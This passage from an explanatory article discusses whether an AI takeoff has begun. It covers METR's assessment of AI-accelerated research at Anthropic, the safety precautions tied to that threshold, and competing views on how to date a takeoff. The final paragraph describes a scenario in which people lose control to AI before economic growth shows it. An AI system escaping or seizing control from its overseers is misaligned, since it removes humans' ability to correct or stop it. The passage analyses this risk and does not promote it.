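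Two other objections dispute the measurements. If the right comparison includes all developers, the speed-up is 1.4, which is some way below the threshold. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic sped up only once, we have much less reason to expect the trend to produce even greater acceleration, so the second condition fails.

The data can't date the crossing precisely, because the uncertainty range extends well below and well above two. The wording can also be read in more than one way, and much of the best evidence is secret. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Still, by METR's account it is plausible that the threshold was crossed in July, and nobody outside the company's circle of reviewers could have known until November.

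The date matters because Anthropic links precautions to the threshold. It plans to keep comprehensive logs of AI development and to research how to protect its systems from the world's best-equipped attackers. If it had a clear lead over its competitors, it would also delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. Most of these measures take time, so they would do more good if the company began them well before it was certain that the threshold had been reached.

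Mowshowitz doubts that the exact wording of a threshold will decide what happens. He expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the danger is obvious. That flexibility could correct a badly worded rule, but it weakens the main advantage of setting a threshold in advance, which is that a company can't talk itself out of acting when a model crosses it.

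### Whether a takeoff has begun

People who think that no takeoff has begun mostly point to the economy. World output is growing by about 3% a year, and no four-year doubling is in sight. By this standard, nobody has had much chance to learn whether the takeoff will be slow. Some add that if a takeoff has begun with so little effect on output, it is closer to what Christiano called fast, because he expected weaker AI to transform the world before stronger AI arrived.

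The strictest proof for this side would be a complete four-year doubling. If growth rose to 19% at the start of 2027 and stayed there, the doubling would be complete at the end of 2030. A single year of 10% growth that clearly came from AI would be earlier evidence, as even Yudkowsky agreed. But the 2027 figures won't be available until 2028, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect that AI will probably have surpassed the best human AI researchers by then.

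Those who think a takeoff has begun point to the faster pace of research at Anthropic, because they consider a sustained acceleration caused by AI enough proof of a beginning. Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. A further rise in the pace of research during 2027 would make the case that a takeoff has begun much stronger.

They also make predictions that can be tested. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. If people still lead the research in late 2027 and capability scores are rising no faster than now, the acceleration of 2026 will look more like a one-time speedup.

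The disagreement is partly about what "influence" means in the definition of a takeoff. Faster research inside a few companies can cause later influence on the world, but it could also fade before having much effect. A criterion based on output, however, is met late on every back-loaded path. Research is therefore the better place to look for the start of a takeoff, and output can later confirm that the faster research had a wider effect.

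A third group doubts that a takeoff has a starting date. Astral Codex Ten compares Christiano's picture with the Industrial Revolution, in which inventions changed the world over decades without a single moment when "industrialization happened". The uneven abilities of current AI make a date even harder to choose. Bostrom measured takeoff from the arrival of a machine roughly as intelligent as a human, but today's systems can solve famous mathematical problems and still fall short of what Epoch AI expects of its own employees. They passed the human level years ago on some tasks and haven't reached it yet on others.

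This group can accept dates for particular events, such as the year AI first wrote most of a company's code. They would accept that the whole takeoff had one beginning only if someone showed that a single change mattered far more than everything before it. If a system went from ordinary assistance to running all of a company's research within a few weeks, that might persuade them. Even then, the takeoff's date would be clearer than its duration. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

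The end of a takeoff may be easier to recognize than its start, but only in some futures. If AI transforms the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, a one-year doubling of world output will be hard to miss. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, output grows at an ordinary rate until people have lost control, so anyone who insists on economic proof would never get it.
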